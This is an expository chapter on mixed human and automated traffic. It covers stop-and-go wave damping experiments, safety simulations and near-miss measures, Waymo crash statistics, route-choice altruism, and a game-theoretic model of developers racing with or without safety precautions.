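The threshold share of automated cars depends as much on how well those cars absorb waves as on how badly people drive. If an automated car's factor is 1 or more, it doesn't shrink the waves that reach it, and no share of such cars is enough.

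In a long line of cars, a small change in the share of automated cars has a large effect on how a wave grows or shrinks. If each human-driven car multiplies the wave's size by 1.05 and each automated car multiplies it by 0.5, the wave grows about tenfold over 200 cars when 5% are automated, but shrinks to about an eighth of its size when 8% are. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (Wang, He and Li, 2026) cites simulations in which well-designed automated cars suppressed waves at shares of 5% to 10%, which is consistent with this range.

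The automated cars also have to be spread out. Ten of them in a row, followed by 140 human drivers, satisfy the condition on average, but a wave that starts just behind the ten can stop traffic long before it reaches the next group of automated cars. Clustering can help automated cars survive, but each one is most useful for damping waves when it drives among human drivers.

### One steady car on a circular track

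Stern and colleagues put 21 or 22 cars on a single-lane circle 260 metres around. In one car, a computer could control the speed while a person steered. The other drivers were told to drive as if in rush-hour traffic, to catch up if a gap opened, and not to pass. If each of 20 human drivers amplified a wave by 5%, the remaining car would have to cut it to less than 38% of its size on every lap for the wave to shrink.

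Waves appeared in all three experiments before the controlled car began to damp them. In the first, the car held a set speed and slowed only when it came too close to the car ahead. In the second, a trained driver did the same by hand. In the third, the computer set the target speed to the car's average over the previous 38 seconds, roughly one lap, and sped the car up slightly when the gap ahead grew large. The table compares the period when waves first appeared with the best period under control.

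| | Automatic, set speed | Trained driver, set speed | Automatic, own average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in speed | −80.8% | −49.5% | −54.7% |
| Fuel per kilometre | −42.5% | −22.1% | −28.1% |
| Hard braking | −98.6% | −76.2% | −74.4% |
| Cars per hour | +14.1% | +9.8% | −2.5% |

In the first experiment, hard braking fell from 8.58 to 0.12 events per car per kilometre. The trained driver's results show that the effect depends on how a car is driven rather than on automation itself.

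Choosing the best period makes the results look more dependable than they were. The first car did best at a set speed of 7.5 metres per second. The team then raised the set speed to 8 metres per second, slightly faster than the traffic, and the wave came back. When the car returned to 7.5 metres per second two minutes later, traffic was only about half as smooth as before. The gain in traffic flow is also doubtful, since the track carried the most cars per hour after the driver had taken back control of the speed.

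The steady car could influence the others because nobody could pass it. A driver behind it, cautious or reckless, cannot go faster than it does for long. This holds even if the driver does not recognise the car as cautious, approve of it or benefit from copying it. The steady car also loses little, because it covers the same distance as a car that keeps stopping and starting, with less braking.

A circular road also helps the steady car because the same wave returns to it every lap. On a straight road such as a motorway, a wave that gets past one steady car moves on to the traffic behind. Lyu and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which one method of damping waves performed differently on the two kinds of road.

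### A hundred cars near Nashville

In November 2022, a group of universities and carmakers called the CIRCLES Consortium tried the method in rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24, near Nashville. Jang, Lee and Bayen (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, call it the largest field test of traffic-smoothing automated cars as of 2023. The test used 100 ordinary cars, which people still steered. As Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a central computer estimated traffic conditions further along the road and sent each car a target speed. In 97 of the cars, a small computer then adjusted the factory-fitted adaptive cruise control by imitating button presses. Along a four-mile stretch, 276 roadside cameras recorded every vehicle.

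The controller in those 97 cars had learned by trial and error in a simulator. Its score fell if the car accelerated or braked sharply, strayed from the target speed, or let the gap become too short or too long. It also fell as average fuel use across the simulated vehicles rose, so the training rewarded the controller for saving other drivers' fuel as well as its own car's.

The team expected its cars to make up only 1% to 3% of the traffic, and their controllers were active 38% of the time on 16 November and 78% on 17 November. Even on the second day, the active share was therefore only about 0.8% to 2.3%. If each human driver amplifies a wave by a factor of 1.05, a 2% share can stop waves from growing only if each automated car removes more than 90% of a wave. The waves persisted, as Lee and colleagues had expected.

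The evidence that the cars weakened the waves is anecdotal. Lee and colleagues describe one wave that shrank as it passed two active cars, grew as it passed four inactive ones and shrank again when it met more active cars. They also point to a patch of heavy fuel use on 16 November where all the controllers were off. But heavy congestion may explain why they were off, since the controller in at least one of the experimental cars could switch on only above 20 miles per hour and could switch off when the car ahead braked very hard.

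*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) gives a more precise measurement for a single car, a Toyota with a different controller that drove through one wave in one of the road's four lanes. Speed variance was 19.6 m²/s² among the cars up to 1,400 metres ahead of the Toyota and 9.4 among those up to 400 metres behind, a drop of 52%. In a lane without an automated car, the wave continued through the traffic.

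The effect faded with distance, and oscillations began to return about 600 metres behind the car. Variance was 22% lower behind the car than ahead of it when Hayat and colleagues counted every car up to 1,000 metres back, but 5% higher when they counted up to 1,400 metres.

These numbers give two rough estimates of the influence threshold on a real motorway. A 52% drop in variance means that swings in speed fell to about 69% of their former size. If each human driver amplifies waves by a factor of 1.05 and each steady car reduces them by a factor of 0.69, steady cars would have to make up about 12% of the traffic to stop waves from growing. Alternatively, one steady car every 600 metres in each lane might be enough to damp each wave before it grows back. At 40 cars per kilometre in a lane, that is one car in 24, or about 4%. Both estimates rest on one car and one wave, and the cars ahead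 of it may have driven through a rougher part of the wave than those behind.

*Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025) reports energy savings of 15% to 20% in the field test, but only for traffic near the controlled cars, not the whole motorway. Lee and colleagues estimated fuel use from each vehicle's speed and acceleration and the slope of the road, whereas Stern and colleagues read it from devices plugged into the cars. A later paper, *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026), uses more than 500,000 vehicle trajectories, recorded on the same stretch of road over nine weeks in 2024, to study how much smoothing could reduce emissions, rather than the effect the 100 cars had.

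None of these tests measured crashes. Smoother traffic with less hard braking may well be safer, but the results on speed and fuel do not show that it is.

In Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022), Benjamin Seibold, a mathematician who worked on the test, said the cars would "not eliminate congestion" but would benefit every vehicle on the road. However, buyers have little reason to choose a steady car, because the driver behind one gets the smoother ride without buying one. A population can therefore be above the influence threshold but still below the adoption threshold.

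### Automated cars that amplify waves

The cars near Nashville had controllers built to damp waves, but most automated cars do not. Lyu and colleagues fitted the Intelligent Driver Model to four-second pieces of recorded journeys, with a separate fit for each combination of human or automated follower and human or automated leader. They then simulated traffic with different shares and arrangements of automated cars. In most of the conditions they examined, automated followers were more likely than human ones to amplify slow disturbances.

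Grouping the automated cars together made this worse, because each one amplified the disturbance it received from the one before it, and the simulated jams became more persistent. Although the automated cars made traffic less stable, they increased its flow at medium and high speeds. They reduced it at low speeds.

A cautious automated car can keep a safe distance and never cause a collision, yet still pass every stop-and-go wave it meets on to the cars behind. Because such a car doesn't steady the traffic, counting automated cars is a poor way to tell whether a road has passed the influence threshold.

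Longer gaps are only a partial remedy, and they take up road space. Suppose that cars five metres long travel at 20 metres per second, each leaving two metres plus the distance it covers during a set time gap. If all of them lengthen that time gap from 1.2 to 2.0 seconds (the shortest and longest cruise control settings on the test cars), the lane carries about 1,530 cars an hour instead of 2,320. If only 3% do so, the loss is under 2%. Kumar, Chakraborty and Peruru (2026), in *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow*, also found in simulations that capacity depends on the time gaps drivers choose. In their model, however, replacing all human drivers with automated cars raised capacity by about 7.5%.

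### The gap that other drivers take

To absorb a wave, a car needs spare room in front of it. Suppose the speed of the car ahead swings by 3 metres per second either side of its average, in a wave that takes 38 seconds to pass. If the car behind holds a perfectly steady speed, the gap between them grows and shrinks by 18 metres either side of its average. The steady car therefore needs an average gap of at least 20 metres, compared with the 12 metres that the example driver keeps, and at times the gap will reach 38 metres.

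The gap a cautious car leaves ahead can calm the drivers behind it, but on a motorway with several lanes it also gives drivers alongside room to cut in, which can't happen on a single lane. Stern and colleagues anticipated this problem and designed their controllers to avoid very long gaps.

A single cut-in delays the steady car by only about two seconds, because in a lane that carries 1,800 cars an hour, one car passes every two seconds. That is far less than the ten seconds lost on the narrow street. The driver who cuts in gains time, but everyone further back in the lane, including the human drivers, also loses the same two seconds.

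The loss of influence may matter more. If a driver moves into the lane and takes half of the steady car's spare room, the steady car can absorb only about half of the wave, and the lane has one more human driver to amplify it. The product of the factors rises from 0.99 with 14 human drivers per automated car to 1.04 with 15, so waves grow again, although the lane the driver left has one car fewer.

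The controller that Hayat and colleagues tried in the field test guaranteed safety only if nobody made an unsafe lane change, and a close cut-in could switch it off. The driver then had to rebuild the gap before switching it back on. Most of the other cars relied on their factory-fitted cruise control to respond to cut-ins.

Lee and colleagues also describe a method for cars whose acceleration the team could control directly. When another vehicle cuts in, the measured gap suddenly shrinks, and an ordinary controller may brake hard even though there is plenty of room. The method first checks for danger, using the time gap and the time to collision at current speeds. If it finds none, it blends the new braking command with the previous one so that the car slows gently. In one recorded case, a car cut in 65 metres ahead and the method smoothed the response for 2.9 seconds.

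This gentle response keeps the cut-in from starting another wave, but it also makes cutting in easy. A car that closed the gap to keep others out would lose the room it needs to absorb waves and have to brake harder whenever the traffic ahead slowed. Conditional caution, which works at a one-lane bridge, is therefore harder to apply here without losing the benefit to the traffic behind.

How often drivers take the gap remains uncertain. Lee and colleagues report speed, flow and fuel results from the field test, but not the number of cut-ins. The cruise controllers were trained in a simulator with only one lane, where nobody could cut in, and Lyu and colleagues also left lane changes out of their simulations. If drivers on motorways exploit steady cars when changing lanes, as many did in the Penn State driving simulator, a single-lane calculation will underestimate the share needed.

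### When a small minority changes nothing

Cars can also influence traffic through the roads they choose. When cautious or altruistic drivers choose a slower road to relieve a faster one, selfish drivers can cancel the effect completely. A steady car, by contrast, has some effect on the cars just behind it even if no other car drives steadily.

Suppose 1,000 cars travel from a suburb to a city every morning by one of two roads. The main road takes 10 minutes plus 2 minutes for every 100 cars on it, and the back road takes 18 minutes plus 2 for every 100 cars. If all drivers are selfish, 700 take the main road and 300 take the back road, and both roads take 24 minutes. This is a *Wardrop equilibrium*, in which no driver can save time by switching. Average travel time would be lowest, at 23.6 minutes, if 400 drivers took the back road.

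Now suppose some drivers are altruists who always take the back road. If there are 200 of them, only 100 selfish drivers join them there, because with any more the back road would be slower than the main one. Both roads still take 24 minutes, so the altruists have no effect on travel times.

| Altruists | Main road | Back road | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 30% | 24 min | 24 min | 24.0 min |
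| 35% | 23 min | 25 min | 23.7 min |
| 40% | 22 min | 26 min | 23.6 min |

The altruists begin to help only when they exceed 30% of the drivers, the share that would have used the back road anyway. Yogeshwer Sharma and David Williamson proved more generally that, on separate roads where each additional car adds the same delay, this threshold is the smallest number of cars that selfish driving puts on any road that ought to carry more. Guni Sharon and colleagues studied a related threshold, the smallest share of compliant drivers needed for the best possible traffic flow, which is 40% in the example.

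When altruists make up 30% of drivers or fewer, they lose no time. At 40%, they lose two minutes each and the selfish drivers gain two, so the minority starts being exploited as soon as it becomes useful. A central operator could spread the loss by sending different cars along the back road each day, which would be hard for individual altruists to arrange.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model of a motorway bottleneck where an entrance lies just before an exit, so cars joining and leaving have to cross paths. Cars going straight on can stay in the affected lane or move to the next one, though changing lanes takes time and effort. Human drivers choose whichever is better for themselves, while a central operator directs the automated cars to reduce total delay, knowing how people will respond.

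When human drivers are selfish, adding automated cars never increases the delay, but it reduces the delay only when the automated share reaches certain critical levels. These levels can be far apart, and adding cars between them makes no difference. Wang and colleagues also let drivers differ in how much weight they give to other people's delay, which shifts the critical levels. The wave-damping cars were tested physically, but this model has not been tested at a real junction. Even so, its results give operators a reason not to abandon a scheme just because the first few cars made no difference.

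## System safety as the share of cautious cars rises

Smoother traffic is not necessarily safer. No public road yet has enough automated cars for anyone to measure how safety changes when they make up 20% or 60% of traffic, so researchers study those shares in simulations. Robotaxis provide crash records from real streets, but they are still a tiny part of the traffic there.

### How a safety simulation works

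A traffic simulator such as SUMO or Vissim moves every car in small time steps. A car-following model sets each car's speed, and other rules control when it changes lanes or enters a junction. Researchers create driving styles by changing the parameters. An aggressive driver, for example, keeps a shorter time gap to the car ahead and moves into smaller openings than a cautious one. *Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulates roads of two to four lanes with aggressive, normal and cautious human drivers in adjustable proportions.

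In a *sweep*, researchers simulate the same traffic with different shares of automated cars, such as 0%, 20% and 40%. They repeat each simulation several times because cars arrive at random moments and drivers vary.

Many car-following models avoid collisions by design, so a simulation may contain no crashes to count. Researchers use *surrogate safety measures* instead, which are counts of near-misses. *Time to collision* (TTC) is how long a car would take to hit the one ahead if neither changed speed:

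TTC = gap / (speed of rear car − speed of front car).

It is defined only while the rear car is faster. *Post-encroachment time* (PET) applies where paths cross. Rahmani and colleagues define it as the time from when the first car leaves the shared patch of road until the second car enters it.

Suppose a car turns left across an oncoming lane and clears it in 1.8 seconds. An oncoming car is 45 metres from the crossing point, travelling at 15 metres per second, and another car follows 15 metres behind it at the same speed. If the oncoming car keeps its speed, it reaches the crossing point after 3.0 seconds, so the post-encroachment time (PET) is 1.2 seconds. If it is cautious and immediately slows to 10 metres per second, it arrives after 4.5 seconds. But the car behind is then closing at 5 metres per second, and if its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap shrinks to 7.5 metres in that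 time.

| | Oncoming car carries on | Oncoming car slows |
|---|---|---|
| PET with the turning car | 1.2 s | 2.7 s |
| Lowest TTC with the car behind, before its driver reacts | none | 1.5 s |

With a limit of two seconds for both measures, each column contains one violation. Braking removed the near-miss at the crossing but created another behind the car that braked, so counting only one measure would misstate the effect of caution.

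Both measures have other weaknesses. Two cars travelling at 30 metres per second with three metres between them have no defined time to collision (TTC) as long as their speeds match, so neither measure captures the danger. A single TTC limit also doesn't account for reaction time. If an automated car reacts in 0.1 seconds and a person in 1.5, a TTC of two seconds leaves the car 1.9 seconds to brake and the person half a second, but the limit counts both as the same near-miss.

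### The CoEXist driving styles

A simulation's parameters determine what "cautious" means. Several studies take their parameters from CoEXist, a European project launched in 2017 to prepare cities for mixed traffic. CoEXist's *General impacts and Design recommendations* ranks the project's four driving styles from "very cautious" to "superhuman", and Olstam, Johansson and colleagues (2020) describe them in detail in *An Approach for Handling Uncertainties Related to Behaviour and Vehicle Mixes*.

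| Style | Aim | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Rail-safe | Avoid being in any accident | Follows a fixed path and can stop for anything that might enter it |
| Cautious | Avoid causing any accident | Keeps enough room to stop even if the car ahead stops instantly |
| Normal | Drive like an average person, without the errors | Keeps gaps similar to a person's and always obeys the road rules |
| All-knowing | Keep traffic moving | Predicts everyone perfectly, keeps short gaps and forces its way in when necessary |

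The rail-safe style is very slow near people. When a shuttle passes a pedestrian who is one metre from its path and could step in front of it within a second, its safe speed depends on how hard it can brake. If passengers are standing, it can brake at only 1.2 metres per second squared, so it must slow to about walking pace. If they are seated and wearing seat belts, it can travel at 18 km/h.

The cautious style assumes that pedestrians will not suddenly jump into the road, but it still keeps what Olstam and colleagues call the "brick wall" distance, about 65 metres at 72 km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warned against this extreme setting. A cautious car also needs that much room to change lanes, and it can rarely find it in heavy traffic.

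Dahl (2018) expects even the normal style to be safer than human driving, because it removes inattention, tiredness and misjudged distances. That gain would come from capability, with no extra caution. The all-knowing style depends even more on capability. In a simulation, an all-knowing car can take a small gap at little risk because the simulator has data on where every car is going. The same gap would be reckless for a car that had to guess where the others were going. Olstam and colleagues do not expect anyone to build an all-knowing car in the foreseeable future, so a simulation in which such cars outperform cautious ones is weak evidence that real cars should be less cautious.

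A single car may also use several driving styles. In Olstam and colleagues' scheme, an intermediate automated car drives normally on motorways and cautiously on urban streets. A city could therefore have a high share of cautious cars in its centre and a low share on its ring road, even if the same cars use both.

### Near-misses at different shares

In *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments*, Sekar and Nezamoddini (2025) simulated a junction with traffic lights and three lanes on each approach. They ran the simulation 20 times at each of six shares and counted safety violations based on time to collision. The overall score combines safety, delay and other goals, and closer to zero is better.

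| Automated share | Violations (average) | Change from 0% | Standard deviation between runs | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5,540 | | 1,179 | −344 |
| 20% | 5,025 | −9.3% | 1,237 | −384 |
| 40% | 4,817 | −13% | 1,570 | −472 |
| 60% | 4,931 | −11% | 804 | −342 |
| 80% | 4,990 | −10% | 1,177 | −425 |
| 100% | 5,417 | −2% | 1,010 | −414 |

The spread between runs is larger than any of the drops. If the share of automated cars had no effect, a difference as large as the one between 0% and 40% would appear by chance about one time in ten, and more often if the best of five shares is chosen for the comparison. Sekar and Nezamoddini conclude that performance improves up to about 60% and then levels off, but the score at 60% is almost the same as with no automated cars, and the share with the fewest violations has the worst score.

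These automated cars were not cautious either. They followed 0.8 seconds behind the car ahead, compared with 1.5 seconds for human drivers. Sekar and Nezamoddini attribute the near-return of violations to their starting level at 100% to excessive coordination, but the shorter gap could also help explain it. At 15 metres per second, the automated car's gap is 12 metres and the human driver's is 22.5. If the car ahead slows by 5 metres per second, the TTC is 2.4 seconds for the automated car and 4.5 for the human driver. The automated car may be in no more danger, since it reacts much faster, but it is more likely to break the TTC limit.

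*Hierarchical Multi-Agent MCTS for Safety-Critical Coordination in Mixed-Autonomy Roundabouts* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2025) reports that violations of the post-encroachment time (PET) limit at a two-lane roundabout without traffic lights fell from 3.2% when half of the cars were automated to 1.0% when all of them were. The automated cars could calculate each other's movements but had to estimate what human drivers would do, and they applied stricter safety limits around human drivers. If the percentages describe an automated car's encounters, half of those at the 50% share were with human drivers, and automated cars still broke the limit with each other 1.0% of the time, then about 5.4% of encounters with human drivers broke it. Lin and colleagues tested only these two shares, so the results don't show whether the half-automated roundabout was safer or more dangerous than one with only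 human drivers.

### Cautious cars and congestion

Two simulations of the Harbour Toll Road in Jakarta used cautious cars. In *Traffic Flow Analysis in Mixed Environments with Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026), traffic got worse when a few cautious automated cars joined it, and improved substantially only when they made up more than 90% of vehicles. The figures in *Comparing Dynamic Traffic Flow Between Human-Driven and Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which also tested an aggressive style, show the same pattern.

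| Traffic | Average queue delay | Average queue length |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers only | 40 s | 26 vehicles |
| 20% cautious automated cars | 78 s | 60 vehicles |
| 90% cautious automated cars | 24 s | 38 vehicles |
| 90% aggressive automated cars | 14 s | 19 vehicles |

The toll road's 90% threshold is for congestion. Neither simulation reports near-misses, yet the 2025 paper says cautious cars improve safety. Some of its other results are also hard to explain. For example, with 20% cautious cars, the road's maximum flow rose from 1,231 to 1,586 vehicles an hour, although the queue delay almost doubled.

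Speed and grouping can matter as much as the share. Lyu and colleagues found that automated cars kept longer time gaps than human drivers at 10 metres per second but shorter ones at 20 and 30, so the same car can look cautious at low speed and assertive at high speed. They also simulated lines of 100 cars in which automated cars were common and grouped together. At 10 metres per second, the worst 5% of these lines amplified a disturbance by about 3.5 times or more from front to back. That figure fell to 1.4 at 20 metres per second and stayed below 1.05 at 30. Larger swings in speed mean more braking, but Lyu and colleagues did not measure how many near-misses would follow.

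### How caution can add danger

A cautious car can create danger by driving much more slowly than the cars around it. If it joins a road at 10 metres per second while the traffic is moving at 25, a driver 75 metres behind has five seconds before hitting it. If it joins at 20, the driver has 15 seconds.

Unexpected braking gives the driver behind even less time. Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, 18 metres apart, and the rear driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The rear car needs about 41 metres to stop. If the front car brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, it travels 37.5 metres before stopping, and the rear car stops well short of it. If the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared because it has mistaken a plastic bag for a child, it stops in 14 metres and the rear car hits it. The rear driver was following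 too closely for a sudden stop, but would not have crashed if the front car had braked only when necessary.

Drivers behind a slow car on a two-lane road may also try to overtake it. If the slow car is doing 15 metres per second and the overtaking car is doing 20, gaining the 40 metres needed to pass takes about eight seconds. With oncoming traffic also doing 20, the driver needs 320 metres of clear road. It is an open question how often drivers attempt this behind automated cars and how often they misjudge it.

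People may also take more risks because they trust automated cars too much. Joe-Wong, Yağan and Lin (2024), in *Evaluating Autonomous Vehicles’ Safety Benefits in Mixed Autonomy Scenarios*, warn that people may overestimate the cars' ability to avoid accidents. They add that automated cars could cause more crashes by making traffic denser, though smoother traffic would reduce crashes.

### Is the middle of the transition the most dangerous?

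None of these simulations showed crash risk peaking at a middle share of cautious cars. Sekar and Nezamoddini describe 40% as a point of "transitional instability", but they are referring to the overall score, and violations were lowest at that share. The toll road was most congested with 20% cautious cars, though it is unclear whether this made it more dangerous.

A short calculation shows what it would take for risk to peak partway. Let *h* be the risk when two human drivers meet, *m* the risk when a human driver meets an automated car, and *a* the risk when two automated cars meet. If cars meet at random and a share *p* of them is automated, the average risk is

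(1 − *p*)²*h* + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*m* + *p*²*a*.

Mixed meetings, between an automated car and a human driver, are most common when half of the cars are automated. As the share of automated cars grows, the average risk rises and then falls only if mixed meetings are more dangerous than both of the other kinds. The table assumes four crashes per million meetings between human drivers and one per million between automated cars.

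| Automated share | *m* = 3 | *m* = 5 | *m* = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 40% | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 60% | 2.4 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| 80% | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When *m* is 3, every additional automated car makes the road safer. When *m* is 5, the road becomes safer than it was at the start only once more than 40% of cars are automated, and when *m* is 7, that threshold rises to 67%. Separate lanes for automated cars would lower the peak in risk by reducing the number of mixed meetings.

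### What robotaxi crashes show

Robotaxis are now common enough for their crash records to give an estimate of *m* relative to *h*, because nearly every car they meet has a human driver. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without anyone at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates that they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

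| Crashes with an injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The three kinds of crash between vehicles add up to 115 for Waymo and 641 for human drivers, so for injuries *m* is about 18% of *h*. On these figures, risk should fall from the first robotaxi onwards, provided that human drivers keep driving as they do now.

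Waymo's safety record is weakest on rear-end crashes, which make up about half of its injury crashes, compared with a sixth for human drivers. The table doesn't separate cars that hit another car from cars that were hit, but in most of the serious crashes that Understanding AI reviewed, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo.

The human figure of 169 includes both the cars that hit another from behind and the cars that were hit, because Waymo's method counts crashed vehicles. A rear-end crash between two human drivers adds one of each, so human drivers would have been hit from behind about 85 times. If other vehicles did the hitting in nearly all of Waymo's 88 cases, a Waymo is about as likely as an ordinary car to be hit from behind, and its advantage comes from rarely hitting anyone else. The pattern is similar for rear-end crashes in which an airbag deployed. Waymo had 34, and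 half the human total of 57 is about 29. Cautious braking has not obviously made rear-end injuries more common, though Waymo's quick reactions have not prevented them.

Waymo's comparison has several limits:

- The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, and Waymo knows of no reliable way to separate them out. A sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat.
- The injury figures for human drivers include an upward adjustment, because police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes. The true percentage may differ between cities.
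- The comparison leaves out freeways, and the five areas have little snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.
- The totals combine several years of driving, during which Waymo made its cars more assertive, so they cannot show how much of the benefit comes from caution.

The comparison excludes crashes that don't involve contact with a Waymo, which is its most important omission for judging the safety of the whole road. If a robotaxi stops suddenly and the car behind it swerves into a third, the crash doesn't count, even if the robotaxi contributed to it.

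City-wide crash statistics would include such cases, but the shares are still too small. If 1% of cars were as safe as Waymo's, the formula above predicts 1.6% fewer injury crashes between vehicles, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes between years. (The fall is greater than 1% because the human drivers who would have crashed into those cars benefit too.)

There is less evidence about other companies' cars. Joe-Wong and colleagues found little reliable crash data for automated cars in general, and note that Cruise had to pause its driverless tests after one of its cars appeared to have severely injured a pedestrian in San Francisco. On Waymo's page, David Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety says he hopes other developers will publish their crashes and mileage as Waymo does. Until they do, the 18% estimate applies only to Waymo's cars.

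### Human drivers who never adapt

The main criticism of the simulations is that their human drivers behave the same way whether they share the road with one automated car or thousands. Rahmani and colleagues expect real drivers to change how closely they follow and which gaps they accept as they meet automated cars more often, but find surprisingly few methods that model this.

If 10% of cars are as safe as Waymo's, injury crashes between vehicles should fall by about 16%. But 81% of meetings would still be between two human drivers, and if the risk in those meetings rose by about 20%, perhaps because drivers carried over habits they had formed around robotaxis, the whole benefit would disappear. Waymo's comparison with human drivers would not reveal this, and could even make robotaxis look better, because the human drivers would be crashing more.

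Existing research covers parts of the problem. In Lyu and colleagues' simulation, drivers respond to the type of car ahead, but their response doesn't change as they meet more automated cars. The Penn State simulator experiment exposed real people to different shares of automated cars, but only briefly. In Zhang and colleagues' model, drivers learn over time that they benefit from driving aggressively. Economists have also modelled how liability rules affect the care that drivers take.

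Rahmani and colleagues say that researchers lack large-scale data on the same drivers over months or years as automated cars become more common. They add that recorded journeys show how people responded to what an automated car did, but not how they would have responded had it done something else. They suggest that operators deliberately vary how their cars behave and record the reactions. For instance, a fleet could wait slightly longer at stop signs in one district than in another and compare how often people go out of turn.

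### Why the thresholds disagree

The thresholds differ partly because they refer to different outcomes. In Sekar and Nezamoddini's simulation alone, delay was lowest at a 20% share, violations were lowest at 40% and the overall score was best at 60%. Each share was run 20 times, and results varied so much between runs that another set could easily rank the shares differently.

The automated cars differ even more between studies. Those at Sekar and Nezamoddini's junction follow more closely than people do, while the cautious ones on the Jakarta toll road leave long gaps and hesitate to change lanes. Traffic on the toll road improves substantially only when the share of cautious cars is very high, perhaps because they hold up human drivers until few human drivers remain. Where automated cars benefit mainly from predicting each other, as at Lin and colleagues' roundabout, each additional one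 may help a little, with no threshold.

The human drivers in the simulations also make fewer mistakes than real ones. They never look at a phone or run a red light while drunk, so an automated car has little to improve on, and small side effects of its driving style can determine whether the road seems safer or more dangerous. On real streets, Waymo's largest advantage is at intersections, where it had 15 injury crashes instead of 404. With a difference that large, cautious cars may reduce injuries at any share of traffic, even if they add to queues until they are a large majority.

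## Who chooses the disposition: developers, buyers and regulators

Engineers at the company that makes a robotaxi decide how long it waits at a stop sign. Passengers' choices then determine whether the company prospers, and the law determines who pays if the car hits somebody. Companies are therefore the main players in the adoption game, and their payoffs differ from those of their cars. When a cautious car loses ten seconds on the narrow street, its maker loses nothing unless the delay puts off customers.

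### A race between developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models companies that compete to be first to build a powerful AI system. A *safe* developer, the cautious agent in this model, needs *W* rounds to finish and pays *c* per round for precautions. An *unsafe* developer skips the precautions and works *s* times as fast. The first to finish wins a prize *B*, which two developers split if they finish together. In every round they also share a market worth *b*, in proportion to their speed. An unsafe developer earns nothing from this market in a round when someone exposes its methods. With probability *r*, a disaster wipes out all of an unsafe developer's earnings.

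A third type, the *conditionally safe* developer, takes precautions in the first round and then copies its rival's previous choice. If it skips precautions half the time, it runs half the risk.

Suppose that *W* = 100, *B* = 10,000, *b* = 4 and *c* = 1. The prize is worth 100 per round, so market income and the cost of precautions hardly matter. If *s* = 1.5, an unsafe developer that beats a safe one wins the whole prize in about 67 rounds, which is 150 per round. The table shows each developer's average payoff per round from the prize alone.

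| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe developer** | 50 | 0 |
| **Unsafe developer** | 150(1 − *r*) | 75(1 − *r*) |

Developers earn more when all are safe than when all are unsafe if 50 > 75(1 − *r*), which means the risk *r* is above 33%. For any speed advantage *s*, the condition is *r* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Han and colleagues determine which type spreads by comparing the chance that a lone safe developer takes over an unsafe population with the chance that a lone unsafe developer takes over a safe one. In a large population, the safe developer has the better chance if safe developers earn more than unsafe ones when half of their rivals are safe. That requires 50 + 0 > 150(1 − *r*) + 75(1 − *r*), or a risk *r* above 78%. The general condition is *r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

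| Risk of disaster, *s* = 1.5 | Better for the developers | More likely to take over |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

At a risk of 60%, for example, two safe developers get 50 each and two unsafe ones get 30 each. But a developer that skips precautions while its rival takes them gets 60, so each developer does better by skipping them whatever its rival does.

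Safety has an adoption threshold once the risk exceeds 67%, because skipping precautions is then no longer the better choice against a safe rival. The formula gives a threshold of 82% of developers at a risk of 70%, and 18% at a risk of 90%. At a risk of 70%, an almost entirely safe industry could therefore stay safe, even though an unsafe one would be unlikely to change.

Conditional caution does not help in a short race. After one slow round, the conditionally safe developer is behind an unsafe rival and never catches up, so it wins no prize. Adding competitors makes the problem worse because one unsafe team is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones. Han and colleagues found that as the number of teams grows, safety loses over a wider range of risk levels at which it would be better, until it no longer prevails unaided at any level of risk.

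"Better" in this model means a higher average payoff for the developers. Harm to outsiders counts only if it reduces what developers earn, so the model cannot show that speed is better for everyone when the risk is below 33%.

### When the prize is far away

If the race takes a million rounds instead of 100, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so developers care mainly about the market. The chance of exposure then matters more than speed. Suppose this chance is 60% per round and there is no risk of disaster.

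| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe developer** | 1.00 | 2.04 |
| **Unsafe developer** | 0.96 | 1.28 |

A developer earns more by taking precautions, whether its rival is safe or unsafe, because a safe developer gets the whole market whenever an unsafe rival is exposed. Yet two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes monitor less in a long race with low risk, so that developers take more chances. Their analysis again omits outsiders, which matters because monitoring may protect customers at the developers' expense.

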